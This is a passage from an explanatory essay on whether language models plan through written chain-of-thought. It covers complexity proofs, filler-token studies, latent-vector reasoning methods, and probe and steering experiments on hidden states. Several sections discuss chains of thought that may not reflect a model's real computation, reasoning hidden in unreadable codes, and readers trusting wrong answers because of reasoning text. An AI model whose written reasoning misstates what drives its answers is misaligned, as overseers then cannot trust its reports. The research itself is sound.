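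The same is true of ordinary planning software. When a computer runs a classical planner, its processor carries out one small instruction after another, none of which means "unlock the door". The action exists as a structure in the program's data. A critic could fairly reply that a programmer put that structure there, whereas a language model would have to learn any representation of a step during training. That leaves open whether a given model has one, and researchers can look for it with probes and causal interventions.

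The units a model learns also don't have to match the step markers. A model might treat "7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1" as a unit whether or not it follows "Step 1:". It might also write "Step 1:" and "Step 2:" because the prompt asked for numbered steps, while the words between them make no separate contribution to the answer. So the second premise, that markers are ordinary tokens, is true but has little bearing on whether the model represents steps.

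The fourth premise, that planning means putting steps in order as units, holds only for classical planning, since the other definitions don't require discrete steps. A driver who sees a fallen branch and steers around it has planned a path, even though any division of it into steps would be arbitrary.

Someone who holds the token-only view could claim only that chains of thought are not classical plans. Even then, whether a step counts as a unit would depend on what the model can do with it, not on how many tokens it contains. "Pick up the key" is several tokens long. But if the problem changes so that the key is in a drawer, and the model moves the whole phrase to after opening the drawer and before unlocking the door, then it is ordering steps in the sense that classical planning requires.

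### Whether anything but the text persists

The "aha" argument relies on the idea that a model carries nothing from one forward pass to the next except the text. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) build a general account of reasoning on this idea. They imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they came in. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word, and they continue until they have written the solution.

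A person in this position would probably write down intermediate results. They might do several calculations in their head and record only the last one. They might also use abbreviations that would mean something to them ten seconds later but nothing to anyone else. In the same way, according to Levy and colleagues, the tokens of a chain of thought store the state of a computation between forward passes. In their notation, *S*ₖ is the text after *k* passes, *M* is the model and ⊕ means "followed by":

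*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

They illustrate the difference between a state and an explanation with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first is calculated from all the earlier ones. For instance, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that builds the list one number at a time needs the first five numbers to compute 42, but the list doesn't show the multiplications. A second program could add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 when reading it back. This program would work just as well, but its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would mislead anyone who took the numbers at face value.

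Levy and colleagues use this account to argue that a chain of thought is not a reliable explanation of how the model got its answer. The account does not support the token-only view of planning, because a person whose memory resets every ten seconds can still plan by writing on a whiteboard. They could write "try small cases first", find the note ten seconds later and try a small case, and they would depend on the note more than someone with a normal memory. Similarly, a model could use its text as a plan even if nothing but the text persisted. An onlooker should still be cautious about interpreting the whiteboard, because "try small cases first" might be an abbreviation for something else.

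The analogy also makes each forward pass look more isolated than it is. The person in the room has only the words, while a language model also has its key-value cache. It is as if the person also found, beside each word, the notes they had made when they reached it. Levy and colleagues are right that the model could recompute the cache from the text, but a person with such notes could get much further in ten seconds.

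The text still does two jobs that the hidden states cannot. At any given layer, a position can read only what earlier positions computed before that layer, so a result that first appears in the last layer can reach later positions only as a written token, which re-enters the model at the first layer. A token also records which option the sampling software picked, and the hidden states that produced the probabilities don't determine that choice.

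### A concept that was only in the cache

In 2026 an experiment showed that models can use information in earlier hidden states even when the text contains no trace of it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, worked with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers. For each of nine concepts, including cats, love, truth and programming, they found a direction in the hidden states that made the model more likely to talk about it. They then ran the following procedure:

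1. They gave the model a fixed first exchange and added the vector for one concept to layers 21 to 42 while the network built its cache for that text.
2. They stopped adding the vector but kept the cache.
3. They asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message, and measured the probability that it would answer "yes".

The researchers had fixed the first exchange in advance, so the model wrote nothing while the vector was active. The transcript was therefore the same with and without the injection, and any difference in the answer had to come from the cached hidden states.

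When the researchers asked the question without any added context, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document to the prompt that explained how information travels through the cache and included the abstract of an earlier study. With this document, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Across 16 kinds of prompt, random vectors of the same size raised the probability by an average of only 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors. The injection did not just make the model say "yes" more often. Its answers to easy factual questions barely changed, although answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points.

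The hidden states also carried information about which concept had been injected. The researchers gave the model a numbered list of the concepts in random order and read its preferred number from a layer near the end of the network. With the best prompt, that number was correct 99.9% of the time when the concept was programming, but never when it was cats or bread. Overall, the layer's output carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept.

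The effect depended heavily on the prompt and the model. The document that had helped Qwen lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mostly because Llama began to report injections that had not happened.

This disproves the claim that later passes can use nothing from earlier ones except the words. It does not refute State over Tokens, which describes ordinary generation, where the network computes the cache from the text and could rebuild the same cache from that text, apart from rounding differences. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues put a concept into the cache that the text would never have produced. If they had deleted the cache and run the same text through the network again, the concept would have disappeared.

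The experiment therefore shows that a route exists and that later processing can pick up meaningful content from it. It does not show how much models use the route when they write out steps, and a concept such as "programming" is not a plan. The technique comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the setting as unlike anything models encounter in training or use. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how an injected concept leads the network to answer "yes" by suppressing features that normally favour "no". It also warns that the mechanism may not apply to other behaviour.

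Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models in such experiments are monitoring themselves. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without editing its hidden states. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The models may only be detecting that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues also argue that every computation in a language model uses hidden states, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody regards that as introspection.

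This is a serious objection to claims about self-awareness, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say they have not established self-awareness in any strong sense. It matters less for planning, because a goal in the hidden states could guide what a model writes even if the model can't report having it, just as the robot's planner can use a goal without representing itself.

### The burden of proof

The only sound part of the token-only argument is that claims of planning need evidence. Suppose a model has learned from many human solutions to write "First I will…" and then a numbered list, and does so for 90% of hard problems. The list is evidence of planning only to the extent that planning makes it more likely, so if the model would write the list just as often without planning, seeing it should not change anyone's estimate of whether the model is planning.

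This argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who infers planning from the look of the text. A model could copy clear numbering, a confident tone and an occasional "wait" from people who really were planning. In one of the Kambhampati group's studies, people who saw a model's reasoning became more willing to accept its wrong answers.

Tool calls make it somewhat easier to show that steps are more than tokens. When a coding agent writes "Next I will run the tests" and then runs them, the test run happens outside the text, and anyone can check that it matches the sentence. But the match doesn't show that the agent ran the tests because it had written the sentence. Agents very often run tests after changing code, so this one might have done so anyway.

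## The argument that written reasoning is planning

The planning view accepts the same facts about the mechanism as the token-only view and draws the opposite conclusion. In full, the argument runs:

1. By writing down intermediate results, a model can compute things that it cannot compute in one forward pass.
2. The text can state goals, subgoals and rejected options.
3. Later tokens depend on that text.
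4. Training rewards text that leads to the goal.
5. A system that works this way is planning, whatever units its output comes in.

So a model that reasons in writing is planning. Mathematical proofs support the first premise, but a model could satisfy it without planning anything.

### What fits into one forward pass

A network has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence, however long the input is. Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with circuits, which are made of simple gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length *n*. The class TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs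 are 1.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that connect these circuits to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The usual proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and joins these circuits. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the resulting circuit. The network can solve only problems in AC⁰ if it stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits, or in TC⁰ if the number of bits grows with log *n*.

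Parity is the standard example. A string of 0s and 1s has odd parity if it contains an odd number of 1s. A model that writes as it goes can work out the parity of 10110110 like this:

| Digit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of 1s so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Parity so far | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even | odd | odd |

The model only has to write the bottom row. Each entry depends on the previous entry and one new digit. The parity flips if the digit is 1 and otherwise stays the same. A string of a million digits needs more steps, but each step is just as easy.

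A model that answers immediately needs another method, such as combining the digits in pairs and writing 1 if a pair has an odd number of 1s and 0 if it has an even number. The pairs 10, 11, 01 and 10 become 1, 0, 1 and 1. Those become 1 and 0, which become 1, so the number of 1s is odd. This takes three rounds for eight digits and 20 for a million. With one round per layer, a fixed number of layers limits how many digits the model can handle this way, though 36 layers would be enough for about 69 billion.

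The model could also count the 1s. An attention head that spreads its weight evenly over the string computes the average digit, here 5/8 or 0.625, and later computation can convert this to a count of five, which is odd. This takes one round at any length, but it needs precise numbers, because changing one 0 to a 1 in a string of *n* digits raises the average by only 1/*n*. The common half-precision format can represent only multiples of 1/2048 between 0.5 and 1, so a single number in that format can't separate neighbouring counts beyond about 2,000 digits.

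Whether a single pass can compute parity depends on the model's numerical precision and the kind of attention it uses. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that fixed precision keeps a model in AC⁰, and no AC⁰ circuit can compute parity for strings of every length. If precision grows with log *n*, where *n* is the length of the string, a fixed number of layers is enough, and in practice one layer can do it. Pan and colleagues' claim that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve parity is therefore too broad. According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), the early proofs against parity applied to models whose attention heads each read a single position, and heads that average over positions are more powerful.

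### What written tokens add

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) had already compared what transformers can express when they answer directly and when they write out a solution. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, gave the first general account of how the number of written tokens matters:

| Tokens written for an input of length *n* | What the model can solve |
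|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L, which need working memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, but nothing that takes much longer than *n*² steps |
| Any power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some power of *n* |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed set of states it is in. A parity checker needs two states, odd and even.

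In the proof, the model writes one token for each step of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the model adds up all the moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what it wrote then.

These results assume precision that grows with the length of the text. The constructions also use a slightly generalised form of the network's normalisation step and an idealised form of attention, in which each head divides its weight equally among some positions and ignores the rest. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that ordinary softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain of thought has no length limit. All of these proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training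 will find them.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for fixed precision. They show that a model that writes *T* tokens can compute anything a circuit with *T* gates can. Each token is the output of one gate. The model appends this token to the context and processes it from the first layer, so it can use all its layers again for the next step.

A very short chain adds little. For an input of 1,000 digits, log *n* is about 10, and ten binary tokens have only 1,024 possible sequences. A circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one the model would have written. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that chains of about log *n* tokens leave a fixed-precision model in AC⁰. For fixed-point numbers with more precision, the limit stays at TC⁰.

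Li and colleagues also tested a harder problem than parity, which is like tracking five cups in a row through a long list of instructions for rearranging them. Following the instructions one by one is easy, but nobody knows how to get the final arrangement with circuits in TC⁰, and complexity theorists widely believe it is impossible. One group of transformers learned to give only the answer. A second group also learned to predict the intermediate arrangements, but could not write them into the context. A third group wrote them out, and only this group did well. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. The second group had seen the same intermediate results in training, so the third group's advantage came from writing them down.

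### The proofs after the results of late 2026

With fixed precision, writing provably expands what a model can compute. Parity is outside AC⁰, but a model that writes about *n* tokens can compute it. With more precision, the benefit is certain only if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, which contains the cup problem, or at least smaller than P. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that it was still unknown in August 2026 whether TC⁰ equals P. If it does, a sufficiently wide network could in principle solve every problem in P in one pass.

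AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory that autumn, but none of the following results decides this one:

- Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it does not imply the corresponding separation for Boolean circuits, the type that the transformer proofs use.
- OpenAI's results included L = BPL and the Unique Games Conjecture, as Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports. The first means that randomness adds no power to programs with very little memory, and the second concerns approximate solutions to optimisation problems.
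- OpenAI also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the subject of Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026). Many claims about hard problems relied on that conjecture, so its failure is a reason for caution about others, but these theorems don't use it.
- Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, describes the first proof that a problem of its kind needs a Boolean circuit that grows faster than its input. The bound is only *n* times a power of log *n*. Separating TC⁰ from NC¹ would take a bound larger than every power of *n*.

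Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model writing about *n* tokens cannot recognise every context-free language, a class that includes the nested brackets of programming languages, unless some algorithm can do so in roughly *n*² steps. The best algorithm they knew of takes about *n*^ω steps, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. Many researchers expected ω to be 2, which would have largely or entirely removed this limit. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI has proved that ω is 9/4. If so, that algorithm is too slow to remove the limit, though a different one might still do so.

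### Serial computation is not yet planning

The first premise is therefore true for fixed precision and probably true in general, but it doesn't establish anything about choosing what to do. In the circuit proof by Li and colleagues, the vectors that mark each position in the text also store the circuit's wiring, including the type of the next gate and where its inputs come from. Someone other than the model fixed the order of the steps, as in column addition and parity.

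Suppose instead that a model has to make exactly 30 cents from one 25-cent coin and three 10-cent coins. It might write "Take 25, 5 left, no coin fits. Put it back. Take 10, 20 left. Take 10, 10 left. Take 10, done." This is also a series of small steps, but here the target controls each step. If the target were 35 cents, the model would keep the 25. The text also records an option the model tried and rejected. If the model then pays with three 10-cent coins, it has acted on the result.

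The rule of trying the largest coin first came from somebody else, just as the method for parity did, but following it can still be planning. A classical planner also follows a search procedure that its programmer wrote. It still plans, because the programmer didn't choose the sequence of actions that the search finds. A model that writes enough tokens can run any polynomial-time program, including search programs of this kind. The theorems therefore show that a model could plan in writing, but they don't show that any existing model does.

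The next three premises are meant to close this gap. The second is clearly true, since a model can write "the window needs a ladder, and there isn't one". The rejected option stays in the context, available to every later pass. But, as with a recited recipe, writing such a sentence doesn't by itself show that the model compared any options.

On a weak reading, the third premise is trivially true, because every forward pass takes the earlier tokens as input. Planning requires a stronger reading, in which later tokens depend on what the earlier text means. For example, if someone changed "5 left, no coin fits" to "5 left, one 5-cent coin fits", the model should then take the 5-cent coin. Only experiments that edit the text can show how often this happens.

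The fourth premise helps answer the doubt that training to predict existing text never selects a state for directing the model's own output, which is one reason to doubt that language models have intentions. It helps because reinforcement learning scores text that the model wrote itself. But the reward usually goes to the whole attempt, so a useless sentence in a successful solution gets as much credit as a useful one. Training could also produce a habit, so that after enough practice at making 30 cents, a model might write "10, 10, 10" without trying anything else.

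The last premise, that the units don't matter, is correct, since none of the usual definitions of planning mentions tokens. Whether a particular chain of thought is a plan depends on whether the second and third premises hold in their strong form, meaning that the text represents an outcome or a course of action and that later output follows from that content.

### Tokens without meaning

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought helps through its content or through the extra computation by replacing its steps with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. If a model does equally well with dots, the words were not responsible for the improvement.

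In their 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues had a model write only dots, one for each token the problem seemed to need, and it did no better than when it answered immediately. Li and colleagues think their theory explains why. A dot carries no result back to the first layer, so it doesn't let the model do more steps in sequence.

Dots can still help with work that a model can do in parallel. Each dot adds a position where the network can compute, and later positions can use the cached results. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers on two artificial problems, one of which was to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. There are many triples, but a model can check each one independently. With dots, the models solved problems that they could not solve without intermediate tokens, but they learned to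 use the dots only with specially designed training.

More recent models seem to have gained some of this ability without such training. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested models on competition mathematics and required them to answer without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of the problems right, and 51% when the prompt included irrelevant counting ("1 2 3…") before the answer. Repeating the problem had a similar effect.

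These results weaken the inference from better scores to planning, because some of the improvement can come from tokens that mean nothing. But a fixed row of dots only lengthens the input without adding layers, so a model with dots remains in TC⁰ if its precision grows with log *n* and the number of dots is at most a power of *n*. For the cup problem, unless the widely held conjecture is false, the written tokens have to vary in a way that carries the arrangement forward on long lists, though possibly in a code that people can't read.

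### Whether the text is part of the planner

A supporter of the planning view can accept that no single forward pass makes a plan but argue that the planner is the whole system of network, sampling software and text. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998).

Clark and Chalmers give the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes important information in a notebook. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address and goes there. Inga, who has a normal memory, remembers the address and goes. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was at that address even before he looked it up. To keep this from applying to every book in a library, they add the conditions that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents.

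A chain of thought easily meets the first two conditions while the model is working, since the model can read it on every forward pass. In one respect the case is stronger than Otto's, because everything a model has worked out about a problem can be recomputed from its text, while Otto remembers many things that aren't in his notebook. A chain of thought less clearly meets the third condition, because Otto acts on what he reads, but a model may write one thing and then do another. The chain of thought may also last only until the answer. OpenAI advises deleting it before the user's next question, whereas Otto keeps his notebook.

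Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. Otto's notebook and glasses both affect his thinking, but it doesn't follow that either object thinks. By the same reasoning, a chain of thought could be a tool that the network uses, while all the real processing happens inside the network.

Whether a chain of thought is part of the model's mind or only a tool matters less for planning than for belief. Someone who works out a train journey on paper has planned it either way. The distinction does matter for saying who made the plan. If a user pastes "take three 10-cent coins" into the model's chain of thought and the model acts on it, the combined system has a plan and follows it, but the model didn't devise it.

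### Whether the real reasoning is in the hidden states

A third position rejects an assumption of the planning view, that the important reasoning is in the text. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three explanations of why models do better with intermediate computation:

- The reasoning is mainly in the written text. If so, editing the text should affect the answer more than anything else does.
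- The reasoning is mainly in a series of hidden states, and the text reports it only partly. If so, the model should often settle on a result before writing it, and changes to the hidden states should alter its reasoning even when the text is incomplete or missing.
- What helps is mainly the additional computation. If so, other ways of spending the same amount should work about as well.

Wang argues that the evidence favours hidden states as a default. In some reasoning models, probes can tell whether an answer will be right before the model writes the relevant reasoning. In another experiment, researchers improved accuracy by adjusting a few features in the hidden states, without asking for a chain of thought. In larger models, the improvement nearly matched that from written reasoning. Additional computation alone doesn't explain why those particular features matter.

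Wang acknowledges that much of this evidence is indirect. Some of it comes only from probes, and many experiments changed the amount of computation along with the hidden states. Wang also allows for exceptions. For example, the text is essential when a system passes its written steps to a separate program that calculates the answer.

The theorems suggest that long serial problems are also an exception. If a problem needs thousands of sequential steps and has no shortcut, a model with 36 layers has to write down some of the intermediate results. The hidden states may compute each step, but the text carries results from one step to the next. In the coin example, the hidden states might already rule out 25 before the model writes "no coin fits", so the text would only report that decision. With a few hundred coins of odd values, the model would probably need to write down intermediate results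 to reach the answer.

Wang's position gives the token-only view little support. If a model selects its route in the hidden states and then writes it down, it has planned, and the text records the plan. But the text may be orderly without a plan anywhere if the hidden states only compute the next small step.

### Planning in continuous vectors

Some researchers have built models that do their intermediate work without writing, by feeding a vector back into the first layer instead of a token. The model can then do more steps in sequence, as it can with written tokens, but it does not have to choose a word.

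*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares three such methods. Coconut gradually replaces written steps with hidden states during training. CODI trains a model's hidden states to reproduce the effect of a written chain of thought. The researchers' own method, PLaT, uses two networks, which they call a planner and a decoder. The planner turns the question into a vector, then repeatedly feeds its latest vector back to itself to produce the next one. The decoder can turn each vector into up to eight tokens of text, but this text never goes back to the planner.

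They trained all three, and a model that writes ordinary chains of thought, on school-level word problems. These are the results on GSM8K for a Llama model with about a billion parameters:

| Method | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 49.96% | 93.18% |
| Coconut | 27.52% | 58.07% |
| CODI | 54.55% | 72.37% |
| PLaT | 36.20% | 80.59% |

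CODI beat written reasoning on a single attempt here, but with a Llama model about three times as large, it scored slightly lower than written reasoning (57.16% against 58.88%). Written reasoning beat PLaT on every test in this comparison, with all three base models. The main advantage of working in vectors was that it took less computation. With the small model GPT-2, a written solution took about 26 forward passes on average, compared with 13 for PLaT and six each for Coconut and CODI.

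One of PLaT's networks is called a planner, but the name doesn't show that it plans. The planner is trained to produce vectors from which the decoder can reconstruct a written solution, cut into eight-token pieces that need not match the solution's steps. For a given question, the planner always produces the same series of vectors, and the differences among the 128 attempts come from the decoder. One vector can therefore allow several continuations, but the planner doesn't try out several courses of action and compare them. PLaT also still depends on text to determine when to stop, because the software checks the decoder's output for the words "The answer is:".

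School-level word problems may be a poor test of planning, since most of them have an obvious next step. In his review, Wang cites work in which reasoning in continuous vectors outperformed written chains of thought on tasks where it helps to backtrack and explore several branches at once.

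## Whether models keep track of steps internally

The token-only argument infers from the design of the network that a model has no internal sense of discrete steps. An "internal sense of steps" could be any of four things, and a model could have some of them without the others:

- Architecture: the network has a built-in unit for each step.
- Representation: the hidden states contain learned information about which step the model is on.
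- Use: that information affects what the model writes.
- Report: the model can state where it is in the solution when someone asks.

The token-only view is right about architecture. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that a language model has a hidden state for every token at every layer but none for a whole step. Researchers who want a single vector for "7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1" have to construct it, for example by averaging the hidden states of its tokens. Whether a model represents steps, uses those representations and can report them depends on what it has learned, so only experiments can settle those questions.

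### Reading the step number

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, trained probes to read the step number from hidden states. They used three versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B: Base, trained only to predict text; Instruct, which Meta trained further to follow instructions; and R1-Distill, which DeepSeek trained on written reasoning. The models solved GSM8K's word problems with a prompt to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and to put a fixed marker before the final answer.

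The researchers recorded the hidden states at the token just before each marker, when the model had finished one step but not started to write the next label. For each step number, they trained a separate probe to predict whether the next step had that number.

The probe for Step 1 was more than 99% accurate at every layer of all three models, but this is weak evidence of step tracking because the token before "Step 1:" is normally the end of the prompt, which is the same for every problem. Later steps are more informative. For Step 5, accuracy ranged from 58% to 77% at the lowest layer and passed 90% only after layer 6, which suggests that the network computes the step information instead of copying it from the current token. The Base model's hidden states also contained this information, so it does not come from training a model to reason.

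The probes also worked on text they had not been trained on. The table gives their accuracy at the best layer for each step. MATH-500 is a set of harder mathematics problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Probe for | MATH-500 | MMLU | GSM8K, free format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Step 2 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Step 3 | 98% | 98% | 83% |
| Step 4 | 91% | 92% | 84% |
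| Step 5 | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| Final answer | 99% | 98% | 92% |

For the last column, Sun and colleagues removed the formatting instructions. The Instruct model still wrote "Step 1:" and so on in 64.5% of its answers, and the rest used paragraphs, separate lines, numbered lists or a single block of text. The researchers took hidden states at the natural breaks and applied the probes they had already trained. On the answers without "Step" labels, accuracy at the best layer was at least 84% for every step. Control probes trained on randomly shuffled step labels averaged 59%.

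The free-format figures are hard to interpret without a base rate. A solution contains at most one Step 5, and solutions with "Step" labels averaged 4.6 steps plus a final answer. At that length, a probe that always answered "no" would be right at least 82% of the time. The original probes were trained with equal weight on "yes" and "no" cases, so they did not simply default to "no". But a probe can become biased towards "no" when a researcher applies it to a new kind of text, and it could then score about 84% while detecting very little about the step. Separate accuracies for the "yes" and "no" cases would show whether this happened.

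### What the probes could be reading

A probe that accurately predicts the current step from a model's hidden states might be detecting only the step's number. When a model is about to write "Step 4:" and has "Step 3:" in its context, its hidden states should contain the number 4 because it has to produce that number next. This is a representation of the current step, but perhaps only as a position in a count and not as a stage in the reasoning.

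The answers without labels make this explanation less likely, but the probes could still be relying on text length. A third paragraph always ends later than the second, and the network has access to token positions. Shuffling the probes' training labels doesn't rule out length either, because it breaks the link between the labels and everything that normally goes with them, including length. It shows only that the probes can't fit arbitrary labels. Sun and colleagues controlled for length when they predicted whether a solution would be correct, but they report no such control for predicting the step number.

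Better controls would separate the possible explanations. Suppose a model's steps usually take 40 tokens, so that the third step ends at about token 120. If the model solves the same problem in steps of 20 tokens, token 120 falls at the end of the sixth step. At that token, a probe that relies on text length would predict step three, while one that relies on the number of steps would predict step six. To test whether the probe relies on printed step numbers, a researcher could change "Step 3:" to "Step 7:" in the context. Adding a step that only repeats the previous one would increase the number of steps without making progress on the problem.

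Sun and colleagues argue that the hidden states track progress rather than absolute position, because the probes transfer between models that typically write different numbers of steps (a median of four for Instruct and six for Base). But the probes' labels were absolute step numbers. Step 3 is three-quarters of the way through a four-step solution and halfway through a six-step one, so a probe that identifies step 3 in both is more likely to be detecting the number of steps from the start.

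Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, used stronger controls to study the kind of step instead of its number. They divided reasoning into eight kinds, including recalling a formula, doing arithmetic and breaking a problem into parts. GPT-5 labelled the text, and its labels matched the majority view of human annotators in 64 of 84 sampled passages. The researchers then compared three classifiers on Qwen3-8B's reasoning. They used a score called AUROC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5:

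| What the classifier could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Position in the reasoning | 0.718 |
| The words of the step | 0.849 |
| Hidden states | 0.937 |

The hidden-state classifier still scored between 0.916 and 0.973 when Jeong and colleagues compared only steps from similar relative positions. Position and wording therefore explain only part of the result. Blocking attention to the earlier reasoning changed the signal at the start of a step, so the model computes that signal partly from the earlier steps.

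Models also seem to have a separate representation of how important a step is. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that, before the model had written the later steps, probes could predict how much a step mattered to the final answer. The predictions did not correlate with the step's length or relative position.

Text length is a more serious problem for *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which grouped steps into five clusters and found that the clusters tended to occur in a regular order. The paper described each step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of a matrix that accumulates over all the steps so far. Adding a step can never make these eigenvalues smaller, so early and late steps could fall into different clusters even if they had the same content.

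A model can also track the state of a problem without tracking which step it is on. Pan and colleagues describe neurons in the later layers that correspond to discrete problem states and update with each written step. For example, a model working out the parity of a string of digits needs to represent whether the count so far is odd, but not which digit it has reached.

### How much of the reasoning is done

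Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens without numbered steps, so some researchers look for progress through the whole chain of thought instead. If a model has written *k* tokens and will write *r* more, its progress is *k*/(*k* + *r*). *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2025) divides progress into ten equal ranges and trains probes to predict which range a hidden state came from. The data were chains of thought from three models on about 25,000 mathematics questions.

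Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The best probe, on a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, was right 35.9% of the time, and its average error was about one range. On chains of thought longer than 16,000 tokens, which the researchers had kept out of training, its accuracy fell to 21.2%. The accuracy of the probes for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a smaller model specialised in mathematics, fell from about 29% to 13%.

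Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that these probes may partly rely on token position and expected length, so they do not treat the result as conclusive evidence that models track progress in meaning. A program given only the token count could make similar estimates. If chains of thought averaged 4,000 tokens, it could guess at token 1,000 that a chain was 25% complete. The drop on long chains is consistent with the probes having partly learned typical lengths, but unfamiliar text could also have caused it.

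How far a model has progressed through its chain of thought isn't always definite, because the total length can depend on which tokens the software samples next. After 1,000 tokens, a model might finish in another 1,000 or another 3,000, which would make it 50% or 25% of the way through. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured this uncertainty by sampling several continuations from the same point, and found the smallest spread for Qwen3-4B.

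### Whether the information affects the output

To test whether a model uses the step information in its hidden states, researchers have to change those states. Sun and colleagues took the average difference between the hidden states just before the final answer and those just before a step marker. Adding this vector during generation made solutions shorter, and subtracting it made them longer. Accuracy changed by only about one percentage point at low strengths, but the model began to repeat itself at high strengths.

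The experiment shows that a signal for stopping or continuing affects what the model writes, but not that the model uses the step number. To test that, a researcher could replace the part of the hidden state before Step 4 that encodes the number with the part typical of Step 2, and see whether the model writes "Step 2:" or repeats earlier work.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues found that the hidden states of correct and incorrect solutions were similar in the early steps but diverged later. A classifier using the hidden states from late steps predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of up to 0.87, compared with about 0.65 for one that used only the number of steps. To try to correct mistakes, the researchers averaged the hidden states of correct solutions at each step. When a new solution's hidden state was too far from the average for its step, they shifted it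 back toward that average.

This raised accuracy from 75.44% to 83.04% on six-step problems and from 67.69% to 75.38% on seven-step problems. It made almost no difference on problems with five steps or fewer. The hidden states between steps therefore matter for getting the right answer, but the researchers' software, not the model, counted the steps and chose which average to apply.

In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) found a direction *θ* in the hidden states of two DeepSeek reasoning models from which they could estimate the fraction of the reasoning completed. They then added a multiple of *θ* to the hidden states during generation to try to speed up the models' progress. One problem was to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them must sit together. The unmodified model repeatedly expressed doubt about its reasoning and had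 not finished after 2,048 tokens, while the modified one reached the correct answer, 720, in 806 tokens.

Eisenstadt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use the progress estimate. But they made the change at the last layer, where the network only has to multiply the hidden state *h* by the output matrix *W* to score the possible next tokens. Leaving aside any rescaling, the new scores are:

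(*h* + α*θ*)*W* = *hW* + α*θW*

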